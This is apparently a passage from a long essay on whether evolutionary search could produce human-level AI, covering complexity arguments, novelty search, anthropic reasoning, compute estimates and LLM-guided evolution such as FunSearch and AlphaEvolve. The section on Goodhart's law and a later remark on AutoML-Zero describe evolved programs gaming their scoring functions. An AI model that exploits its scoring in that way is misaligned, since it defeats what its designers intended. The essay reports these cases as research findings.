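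The argument is valid for a machine that follows fixed rules, but it shows only that such inventions cannot all be independent in this strict sense. The first billion inventions can be described by the original 100 lines plus an instruction to stop after a billion, which adds about 30 bits. The same is true of mathematics, where a short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, with a proof of each. By Holloway's measure, the list contains almost nothing new after the axioms, yet it includes results that took mathematicians centuries to find. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that small machines can produce whole universes, and that random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity.

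The fable's argument also leaves out random input, although the inventor says his machine uses randomness. If it does, a recipe for its inventions would have to include the random choices that led to them. Most evolutionary programs generate their "random" numbers from a formula and a short starting value, so the fable's limit applies to them. Connecting the computer to a source of physical noise or to data from the outside world removes the limit.

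In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) avoid the problem of noise by using measures that give random strings a low score. Complex states can still arise in a computable system under these measures, but no algorithm can find them in general, so the limit is again on recognition. In *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity*, Chaitin (2010) proved that randomly mutating programs keep evolving in two mathematical models and calculated how fast. His proofs do not settle the matter for real computers because the models rely on an oracle that identifies which mutants would run forever.

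### Brains, biology and useful machines

Holloway exempts people from the limit, writing in Mind Matters that computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate" and that his proof shows the human mind cannot be a computer program. That conclusion needs the extra premise that human inventiveness is unlimited. People have produced a finite number of inventions so far, and no finite record can show that a process will continue forever, as Taylor and colleagues point out about simulations. If the physics of the brain is computable, the theorem applies to brains as well as computers.

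Even Winston Ewert, a researcher close to Holloway who worked with Dembski and Marks, disagrees with him here. Ewert argues that human problem-solving can be modelled as a sophisticated algorithm, according to *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), an episode of the Discovery Institute's podcast ID the Future.

Channon notes that the number of atoms limits the diversity of life, just as memory limits a simulation. These limits can be too high to matter. For example, a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible states, and no search will exhaust them.

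A laboratory that wants a capable AI needs to find only one finite program, so its search can succeed without innovating forever. Tierra's stasis and Geb's logarithmic growth are therefore more serious obstacles than the theorem, because they appear at levels of complexity far below anything an engineer would want.

### Hacks and fixed scores

Holloway's other explanation for why evolving systems stop producing new complexity is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". He argues that optimising a fixed score produces quick hacks and can never produce fundamental insights.

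The hacks are well documented. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects researchers' stories of evolved programs and organisms that subverted their designers' intentions. In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast ways of moving instead grew into tall towers and fell over, briefly reaching a high speed as they fell. AutoML-Zero's accidental formulas for the learning step were the same type of hack.

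Optimising a fixed score can still produce fundamental insights, however. AutoML-Zero did this when it found backpropagation, which was a fundamental insight when people discovered it, but only when the score covered too many different tasks for memorising the answers to work. Goodhart's law describes the gap between a score and what its designer wants, and a better score can narrow that gap. But someone has to notice each loophole, which becomes harder as evolved programs become harder to read.

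### Searching for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a more radical answer in 2008, which was to stop rewarding progress towards the goal. Their method, novelty search, keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* gives the score as

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(φ(x), φ(vᵢ))

where φ(x) describes the behaviour of candidate x, and v₁ to vₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is most similar. If the behaviour of a robot in a maze is the place where it stops, and the three nearest earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 7 metres away, its novelty is 4.

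Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit led robots into those dead ends, which are local optima, and succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search succeeded in 39. Once many robots had stopped in a dead end, stopping there was no longer novel, so the search favored robots that went elsewhere.

Holloway told Mind Matters that rewarding novelty cannot work either, because of the halting problem and Kolmogorov complexity. But novelty search measures distances between behaviours, which any computer can do. It doesn't have to calculate Kolmogorov complexity or prove that novelty will continue.

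The main weakness of novelty search is its dependence on φ, which defines what counts as different behaviour. Taylor and colleagues observe that researchers have to choose this definition as carefully as they would an ordinary score. In a walled maze, a robot can stop in only a few places, and one of them is the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering away from the maze, and the method did little better than ordinary search. The space of possible programs is much more like the opened maze than the walled one.

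People can help by judging which novelties are promising. In Brian Woolley and Stanley's experiment, a person chose interesting candidates from a novelty search to be varied further. According to the abstract that Mind Matters quotes, this produced simpler genomes than the automated searches and was faster even than ordinary interactive evolution, in which a person does all the selecting. This is good evidence for assisted evolution on small problems, but people judge candidates slowly. Someone who judged one a second for eight hours would judge 28,800, about as many as one AutoML-Zero processor core tested in 3 to 14 seconds.

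### Generating the problems too

A simulation may run out of novelty because its organisms have solved everything in their world. POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves the world as well. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses made of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. POET mutates the courses and keeps a new one only if it differs from earlier courses and is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also regularly tries walkers from one course on the others, and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

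These transfers produced stepping stones that nobody had planned. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on one knee. One of its descendants moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up, and later returned to flat ground and outperformed the kneeling walker. POET also produced walkers that could complete very difficult courses. The same training method failed when it started on those courses directly, and training on a sequence of gradually harder courses leading straight to the target also failed for the hardest ones.

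The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it eventually stopped producing courses that were both new and solvable. A 2020 version with a richer way of describing terrain was still adding such courses when the experiment ended. So a fixed description of the world can cause a plateau, which a richer description can postpone. But every course in both versions rewards walking, and neither version could start to reward language or planning. Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) proposes generating environments automatically as part of a larger plan for producing general AI.

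### Inside an evolved network

How a search reaches a solution may also affect what can be built on it. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley compared two kinds of neural network that draw pictures by calculating the colour of each point from its position. The first kind came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The second kind had been trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and its images were almost identical.

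The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with the parts of the face. Kumar and colleagues call this disorderly kind of structure a "fractured entangled representation". They suspect that large AI models have it too, and that it makes them worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things.

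If they are right, evolution could be valuable even where gradient descent reaches the same score with much less computation, because mutations to a well-organised network are more likely to produce something useful. It would also count against Holloway's description of evolved solutions as full of random meaninglessness. But the comparison covers only a few pictures and very small networks, and Picbreeder's visitors chose which pictures to breed. They had no fixed target and often changed direction in response to the pictures that appeared, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of evolution from that of human taste.

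## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that search can succeed?

Human evolution shows that blind variation and selection can produce intelligence, which refutes any argument that such a search must fail. It is much weaker evidence that the search would usually succeed, and repeating evolution by brute force would take far more computation than anyone can buy.

### The argument in steps

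In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the existence of intelligent animals should give engineers similar confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more formal in 2010. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution could do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

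Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this runs two arguments together. One treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not extremely hard and trusts engineers to solve it by some method or other. The other concerns evolutionary search in particular:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
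3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection on a human timescale.
4. Therefore, engineers will before long be able to evolve human-level AI.

Premise 1 implies that intelligence is physically possible, though applying this to software requires the further assumption that a computer can do what a brain does. Premise 2 is that blind search can find intelligence without extraordinary luck, and Premise 3 is that the search is small enough for us to run. People who cite evolution in reply to the scaling objection often establish only the first claim but write as if they had established all three.

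Jeff Clune turned the argument into a research programme in *AI-GAs*, which contrasts two routes to general AI. On the usual route, researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and must eventually fit dozens of them together. Clune proposes instead building an "AI-generating algorithm" that would itself learn the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments it learns in. In 2019 he thought this route was more likely to produce general AI first. He also called it the only approach "that we are certain can work", because it has already worked on Earth.

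That certainty applies only to the full process, which ran across a whole planet for billions of years. Clune acknowledges that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that nobody yet knows which of its features a version using less computation would have to keep. His other evidence is a historical trend from hand-designed systems to learned ones. In computer vision, for example, researchers first wrote the systems by hand, then let a program learn to combine hand-made features, and finally let it learn everything. The trend is real, but gradient descent did most of that learning, so it is better evidence for automation in general than for evolution.

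### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom explain why premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Suppose that workable designs for intelligence are so rare, and so hard to reach step by step, that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces a human-level mind. If the universe is large enough, some planets will still produce one, and everyone who asks whether evolution can produce intelligence will live on such a planet. They will all see that evolution produced intelligence there, exactly as they would if it did so on nearly every planet with life.

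We could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence, but we could easily have found ourselves on one without sonar. For this reason, as Shulman notes in the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, bats and dolphins are good evidence that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve.

How much we can infer from our existence depends on a disputed question in probability. Suppose, for example, that 10¹² planets have life and that we consider two hypotheses equally likely. The "common" hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 of these planets, which would give 10¹¹ civilisations. The "rare" hypothesis is that it evolves on 1 in 10¹⁰, which would give about 100.

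| How we reason | Weight for "common" | Weight for "rare" | Odds on "common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth is a living planet picked at random | 1/10 | 1/10¹⁰ | a billion to 1 |
| We are a random civilisation (self-sampling) | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| More observers make a hypothesis likelier (self-indication) | 10¹¹ | 100 | a billion to 1 |

Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class, here the civilisations that exist. Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so the observation has a probability of 1 whichever hypothesis is true, and the odds don't change. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If intelligence is common, there are a billion times as many civilisations, so the odds rise to a billion to 1.

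Shulman illustrates the intuition behind self-indication with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, the odds are 100 to 1 that the coin landed tails. But the analogy assumes that you were in the directory whether or not you received a call, and it is not obvious that we were in any similar pool before we existed.

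Self-indication also has consequences that many people find unacceptable. If biologists found evidence that favoured the rare hypothesis by a million to one, someone who accepted self-indication would still give odds of 1,000 to 1 that intelligence is common. Philosophers call this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher, who is confident about what the universe contains almost without observing it. Shulman and Bostrom add that if you give any chance to there being infinitely many observers like you, self-indication makes you certain that there are.

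Even self-indication doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. It favours hypotheses on which more observers would see what we see, which is a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation, in a galaxy with no sign of others. If intelligence evolved quickly and almost everywhere, few civilisations would see this.

The self-sampling assumption also has a weakness, because its answer can depend on who counts as an observer. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that this matters less than critics suppose, provided the reference class is large enough for the question. Their method calculates the joint probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists and that a random draw from everyone who exists would pick that person. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the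 second by the same factor, so population size cancels out. In the example above, their method gives even odds.

That result holds only if the universe is big enough that a civilisation would probably arise somewhere even under the rare hypothesis. If only 1,000 planets had life, the chance of any civilisation under that hypothesis would be 1 in 10 million, and our existence would be strong evidence against it. The selection effect can therefore hide extreme rarity only in a very large universe, which cosmologists have not ruled out.

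Daniel Whitmire rejects the selection argument altogether. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) discusses the origin of life, but its reasoning also applies to intelligence. He objects that already having evidence does not make it uninformative. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), which supports his view, explains that nothing distinguished Earth from other planets of its kind before life began, so we may treat it as a typical one.

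This objection amounts to the top row of the table and is hard to sustain. A winning lottery ticket is also just like the others before the draw, but if journalists interview only winners, their interviews don't show how many tickets lost. Similarly, we observe Earth because intelligence evolved here, so Earth's example doesn't show how often evolution fails to produce intelligence.

### Octopuses and crows

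If we can learn little from our own intelligence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, we can learn more from the intelligence of other animals. Observers must find intelligence in their own ancestry, but they need not find it on distant branches of the tree of life. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergence. Like sonar, convergent intelligence avoids the selection effect because observers could exist without it. If one theory implies that 1% of planets with civilisations also have animals with sonar, and another implies 90%, then observing sonar in bats favours the second theory by 90 to 1.

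The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses use tools, remember, communicate by sight and have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect hidden food. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

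These cases make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. That stretch of evolution is probably the most relevant to AI, because an engineer doesn't have to invent cells or metabolism.

Convergent evolution doesn't show how improbable it was for a common ancestor to evolve the traits that all these animals inherited. Eyes may have evolved some 40 times, but this doesn't prove that they evolve easily from scratch, because the common ancestor already had opsins, the light-sensitive proteins that all eyes use, and some of the genes that control how eyes develop. The wormlike ancestor of octopuses and humans may similarly have had some inconspicuous feature that almost never evolves and that made large brains possible. These animals also inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor.

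Even if evolution can readily produce animals as intelligent as crows, the further step to human-level intelligence may be difficult. Octopus brains, for example, may work in a way that does not extend to human-level thought, just as enlarging a chess program would not enable it to do science. The absence of other living species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence of this difficulty than it appears, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so by taking over their habitats or wiping them out. If another species had developed technology first, humans might therefore not be here to consider the question.

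Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, go further and doubt that human intelligence needs a special explanation. They cite comparative research that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals, and they suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives. This makes a smooth path from ape to human more plausible but does not establish one, because a difference of degree can still be hard to cross. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as a bottleneck comparable to the origin of the genetic code.

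### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The timing of human evolution is a separate clue to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth with how long the Earth can support life. The two periods are similar, although he could see no connection between the biology that determines the first and the solar physics that determines the second. If intelligence typically took much less time, we should have appeared earlier in Earth's history, and if it typically took about as long as a planet can support life, the match would be a strange coincidence. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer, so most planets become uninhabitable first, and on the few where intelligence does evolve, it tends to evolve late.

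The "hard steps" model assumes that the route to intelligence includes several steps that would each, on average, take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain the model's odd consequences. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. One lock takes an hour on average, another 10 hours and another 100. The successful people will report spending roughly the same time on each of these three, about 15 or 20 minutes, because anyone who was slow on any of them failed. If one lock took a million years on average, the successful people would still report about the same time.

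For n hard steps in a habitable lifetime t_h, the expected time of step m among the successful planets is

⟨t_m⟩ = m t_h / (n + 1)

so the steps are evenly spaced, with a similar gap after the last one. The chance of finishing within a fraction x of the lifetime is xⁿ. Earth has used about 80% of its habitable lifetime, if roughly another billion years remain. With seven hard steps, about 21% of the successful planets would have finished as early as we did. With 100, fewer than one in a billion would have. We can therefore rule out a history in which evolution needed outrageous luck at hundreds of separate points.

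The lock example also shows that timing bounds the number of hard steps but provides almost no evidence of how hard each one was. A step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰ leaves the same traces as a step that succeeds on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The age of the Earth is therefore little help in deciding which hypothesis in the earlier example is true.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They propose that humans arrived late because the Earth was unfit for them until recently. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the planet's history. Other major innovations also needed the right conditions first, such as enough oxygen for complex cells.

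They also question whether events that seem to have happened only once were really improbable. The same thing may have happened in other lineages that died out without leaving fossils. The ancestors of plants and algae, for instance, acquired their photosynthetic machinery by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this event as unique, but later found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died in the distant past, nobody would have noticed. In other cases, the first organism to acquire an ability may have filled the available niche and prevented others from evolving it.

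Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and Watson (2025) defends a smaller version of it in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. He accepts that planetary conditions caused delays and adds them to the formula. The last of n steps is then expected at (n t_h + Δ)/(n + 1), where t_h is the planet's habitable lifetime and Δ is the total time during which the next step could not occur. The table uses his figures of 5.7 billion years for t_h and 1.5 billion years for Δ. Humans appeared after about 4.6 billion years.

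| Number of hard steps | Expected arrival without delays | Expected arrival with delays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 billion years | 4.3 billion years |
| 3 | 4.3 billion years | 4.7 billion years |
| 4 | 4.6 billion years | 4.9 billion years |
| 7 | 5.0 billion years | 5.2 billion years |

The best-fitting number of steps drops from four to two or three. Watson's candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the origin of complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. Astronomers may be able to test his model. It implies that oxygen-rich atmospheres are rare on other planets, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on planets that are old enough.

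Most of this dispute has little bearing on AI. An engineer doesn't need to evolve photosynthesis, so evolutionary search would look more promising if the improbable steps were all in chemistry and none in the evolution of brains. Only Watson's last candidate matters directly. He includes it because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. But if the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in about a billion, we arrived less than a third of the way through it. That timing doesn't show whether the step was hard, because a single hard step is equally likely to occur at any point in its window, and an easier step that usually takes a few hundred million years would also fit.

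### Evolution's computing bill

Even if intelligence evolves on every planet with life, a laboratory would still need enough computing power to run the search. Most of the effort in evolutionary search goes into scoring candidates, and scoring a brain requires running it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated what it would take to simulate every nervous system that has existed. They started from 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, or 10²⁴ neurons in total, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes from a few operations per second in a very abstract model to about 10 billion in a very detailed one. Simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

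The lower figure seems too low. The least computationally demanding neuron model they mention needs about one operation a second, so 10²⁵ such neurons running a billion times faster than real time would need 10³⁴ operations a second. This doesn't affect their conclusion that a century of progress at the rate of ordinary computer chips would not close the gap.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. The total is

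10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

Nematodes account for most of the computation because there are so many of them. All the human brains alive today, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, perform slightly less computation than the world's nematodes.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Later models may have used more. Poleg cautions in *Frontier training compute* that estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain. Even a tenfold error would hardly affect the comparison.

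| What is counted | Total operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| All nervous systems, lowest estimate (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ | 600 billion times |
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times |
| All nervous systems, highest estimate (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ times |

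According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach Cotra's figure in about 20 years. The rate is very unlikely to last that long, partly because budgets can't keep multiplying. Longer training runs also accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027.

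### What the estimates leave out

These totals cover only brains. An animal also needs a world to act in, which evolution did not have to simulate. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that simulating that world could take much more computation than simulating the brains. The objection is strongest for small animals. Cotra allows each worm only 10,000 operations a second, so if a simple virtual world took a million operations a second per worm, the total would rise a hundredfold, to 10⁴³. The same world would add almost nothing to the computation needed for an animal with a human-sized brain.

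No one knows how realistic the simulated world has to be. Simulating every particle would be hopeless, and giving the candidates robot bodies would slow the search to the pace of real life. Shulman and Bostrom think that nature is unlikely to be the best environment for evolving intelligence, and that an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning would be more efficient. That is plausible, but someone has to design an environment that rewards each small gain in reasoning, and the artificial-life experiments described earlier suggest that this is difficult.

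The selection effect also increases the computation a search should be expected to need, because the estimates cover only one planet's attempt. If only 1 attempt in 10¹⁰ succeeds, and the luck lies in the evolution of brains, a laboratory should expect to need 10¹⁰ attempts, or 10⁵¹ operations by Cotra's estimate. If 1 in 10 succeeds, it should expect to need 10⁴² operations. Premise 3 therefore can't be judged separately from premise 2.

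### Why engineers might need far less

Evolution was not directed at intelligence and produced it wastefully. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. In dangerous surroundings, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as parasites' ability to infect hosts and hosts' ability to resist them. The same lethal mutations arose repeatedly. Survival also depended so much on chance that it was a very noisy measure of how good an animal's brain was. An engineer can partly avoid all of these problems.

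The most obvious way to reduce the computation is to simulate fewer animals. Earth had 10²¹ worms alive at a time because it could feed them, but a search might need far fewer. If it kept only a million animals at a time, the worms would take very little computation, but the larger brains at the end would still take a lot. Running a million human brains for two million years would take about 6 × 10³⁴ operations. That is less than a millionth of Cotra's total, but still about 100 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. Reducing it further would require shorter lives, simpler brains or better-chosen mutations.

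Shulman and Bostrom write that the total reduction in compute could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". Closing the gap between Grok 4's training compute and Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ would take about 14. That is within their range, but the range reflects how little is known, so it can't support a forecast that the search will become feasible. The same uncertainty means that the 10⁴¹ figure doesn't prove it won't.

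Cotra gives a reason to think the true requirement is much lower for AI in general. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a high level, took about 10²³ operations to train. Together, all the animals in Cotra's estimate perform that many in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be less capable than a primitive jellyfish. Cotra therefore gave only about a 10% chance that AI capable of transforming the economy would need more computation than evolution used. But AlphaStar learned mainly by gradient descent, so its success is evidence that engineers can be more efficient than evolution, but not that they can do so using evolutionary search.

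Engineers have outdone evolution before. Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively easy for modern civilisations but hard for evolution. These examples support the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't depend on the method used, but they weaken the case for evolutionary search because people succeeded by using theory and foresight instead of searching blindly.

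### Searching for learners and training them

The comparison between evolution and AI also depends on what we think evolution produced. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. That is one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so the genome cannot specify each connection individually. It mostly specifies how to build a brain that learns. Newborns know no language or mathematics, and what people learn does not pass into their genes.

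Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that evolution is therefore a poor model of how people will create AI. He compares the genome to the code of a learning algorithm, and a person's lifetime to training. Since programmers write that code themselves, he expects the development of AI to involve something like one lifetime of learning, with human designers in evolution's place. On this view, evolution used the 10⁴¹ operations to find a learning algorithm that people may be able to design by thinking.

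In 2023 Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, drew a related distinction between evolution and gradient descent. Evolution searches over learning processes, and each generation has to learn almost everything again. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that store what a network has learned, so training doesn't have to start over. The success of large language models therefore did not come from repeating what evolution did, and evolution's slowness is no reason to expect ordinary training to be slow.

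Both points are sound, and they make evolution a less useful guide to mainstream AI than Moravec supposed. Evolution is an unusually good comparison for AutoML-Zero, though, because that project searched for learning algorithms and started each candidate with an empty memory. The comparison extends to the computation required, because a learner can only be scored after it has learned. AutoML-Zero could test a trillion programs because each one trained for a fraction of a second on tiny images. If every candidate needed a childhood's worth of experience, which Cotra estimates at 10²⁴ operations, a trillion tests would take 10³⁶ operations, or two billion times the computation that went into Grok 4.

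Short proxy tasks would avoid most of that computation, but only if the results transferred to the full task. Evolution provides little evidence that they would, because natural selection acted on learners that spent their whole lives in the real world.

Biology supports the three claims to very different degrees. It shows that matter can be intelligent, and that mutation and selection can produce intelligence through a series of working organisms. This is enough to defeat Bartlett's and Holloway's more sweeping arguments, for anyone who accepts that evolution happened. Clever octopuses and crows are moderately good evidence that such a search usually gets from simple nervous systems to capable animals. The evidence for the last step, to human-level thought, is a single case that we were bound to observe however unlikely it was. Biology's only evidence on whether we could run such a search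 ourselves is a very large estimate of the computation required, and any hope of reducing that amount has to come from computer science.

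## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

When a language model proposes the mutations, evolutionary search can succeed with thousands of candidates instead of millions or more, because the model can make several changes at once that work only in combination. Such searches have improved working software at Google and set records in mathematics. Simpler ways of using the same model often do about as well, so much of this success is due to the model and the people who set up the problem.

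### The loop

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, keep the basic evolutionary loop but replace random mutation with a request to a language model. Each system stores programs with their scores. In each round it picks a few of the better ones, pastes them into the model's prompt and asks for an improved version. It then runs the new program, scores it automatically and adds it to the store if it works.

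Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used FunSearch to look for large cap sets (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three positions along each axis. Large ones can be built from admissible sets, which are collections of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s that obey certain rules. The researchers wrote most of the program, which goes through the possible lists in order of priority and adds each one that breaks no rule. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities, which takes at most about 20 lines. Almost any function that runs will produce a valid set, and the score is the size of that set, so partial success raises the score from the start.

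FunSearch shows the model two earlier programs at a time so that it can combine their ideas, which is a form of crossover. It also divides the population into separate groups, called islands, to keep one early success from taking over the whole population, as happened to the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road. It periodically wipes out the islands with the worst programs and restarts them from better ones.

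AlphaEvolve works on larger programs and can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. In the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain that a user supplies a first program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. The language model's prompt can include equations, research papers and the results of earlier attempts. The model usually replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.

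### Why the edits rarely jam

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared a language model's edits with random ones. They planted up to five bugs in a correct program for four-bit parity and counted how often a single mutation repaired every bug. Four of the bugs were misnamed variables, and the fifth was a wrong number in the final calculation. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts repaired all five. A language model with 300 million weights could repair all five in one edit.

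The model had learned from changes that programmers had saved to public code collections. If a program has four misnamed variables, random mutation has to find each correction separately by chance, but a model that has learned the pattern they share can correct all four at once. It can therefore find improvements that require several changes together, which blind search finds very slowly. Lenat had hoped to get this effect from hand-written rules.

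Parity is a stock programming exercise, so the model may have recalled the answer. Recall is a less plausible explanation for the main experiment by Lehman and colleagues, which used Sodarace, a robot simulator absent from the model's training data. Starting from one mediocre hand-made design, evolution with the model's edits produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, each describing a robot that could walk.

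A program that AlphaEvolve evolved to find faster ways to multiply matrices shows why coordinated edits matter. It penalises numbers that are far from a whole or half number, which requires four pieces of code: a calculation of the distance, a weight for the penalty, a schedule for changing that weight during the run, and an entry in the list of settings to tune. With only one or two of these pieces, the program would crash or behave as before, so selection would not favour blind mutations that produced them. A language model can write all four in one edit. The complete redesign, which also changed several other parts of the program, took 15 mutations.

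Some edits still fail. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, produced 75 candidates when designing AI agents to solve mathematics problems, and about 15 of them did not run well enough to get a score (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*).

The model's knowledge can also narrow the search, because it tends to propose changes like those people have made, whereas blind mutation can try anything. For example, a model trained on human code might not have exploited the scoring procedure as AutoML-Zero's best program did. Lehman and colleagues think ordinary genetic programming keeps an advantage when the target is unlike anything in the model's training data, though some of those searches may need too many mutations to be practical.

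### How many candidates it takes

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch with a language model, then replaced the model with random mutations that inserted, deleted or altered mathematical operations. The target was an admissible set with 3,003 members. With the model, two of five runs found one, which took about two million programs. With random mutations, no run had come within 240 members of the target after more than 50 million programs, and progress had stopped.

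The researchers had tried to adjust the random version's mutations so that it could, in principle, reproduce the best programs the model had written, but they kept finding operations it lacked. It still did better than they expected, which they took as a sign of how much the hand-written framework and the evolutionary loop contributed.

| Search | Source of mutations | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
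| AutoML-Zero, one experiment | Random | 1 trillion |
| FunSearch without its model | Random | Over 50 million, without success |
| FunSearch | Small language model | About 2 million |
| AlphaEvolve | Large language models | Thousands |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent built on a language model | 80 |

The table is only a rough guide, because only the two FunSearch rows concern the same problem. Testing fewer candidates also doesn't necessarily take less computation. At AutoML-Zero's speed, a trillion tests would take between about 30,000 and 140,000 core-hours. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate, so 3,000 such candidates would take around 300,000 hours.

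The main benefit is that each test can use a lot of computation, which would help anyone trying to evolve learning systems. By Cotra's estimate, giving 5,000 candidates a childhood's worth of experience each would take only about ten times the computation that went into Grok 4, a tiny fraction of what a trillion candidates would need. Nobody has shown that 5,000 would be enough.

### Google's engineering results

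Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. One result is a short formula for deciding which machine in a data centre should take the next job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

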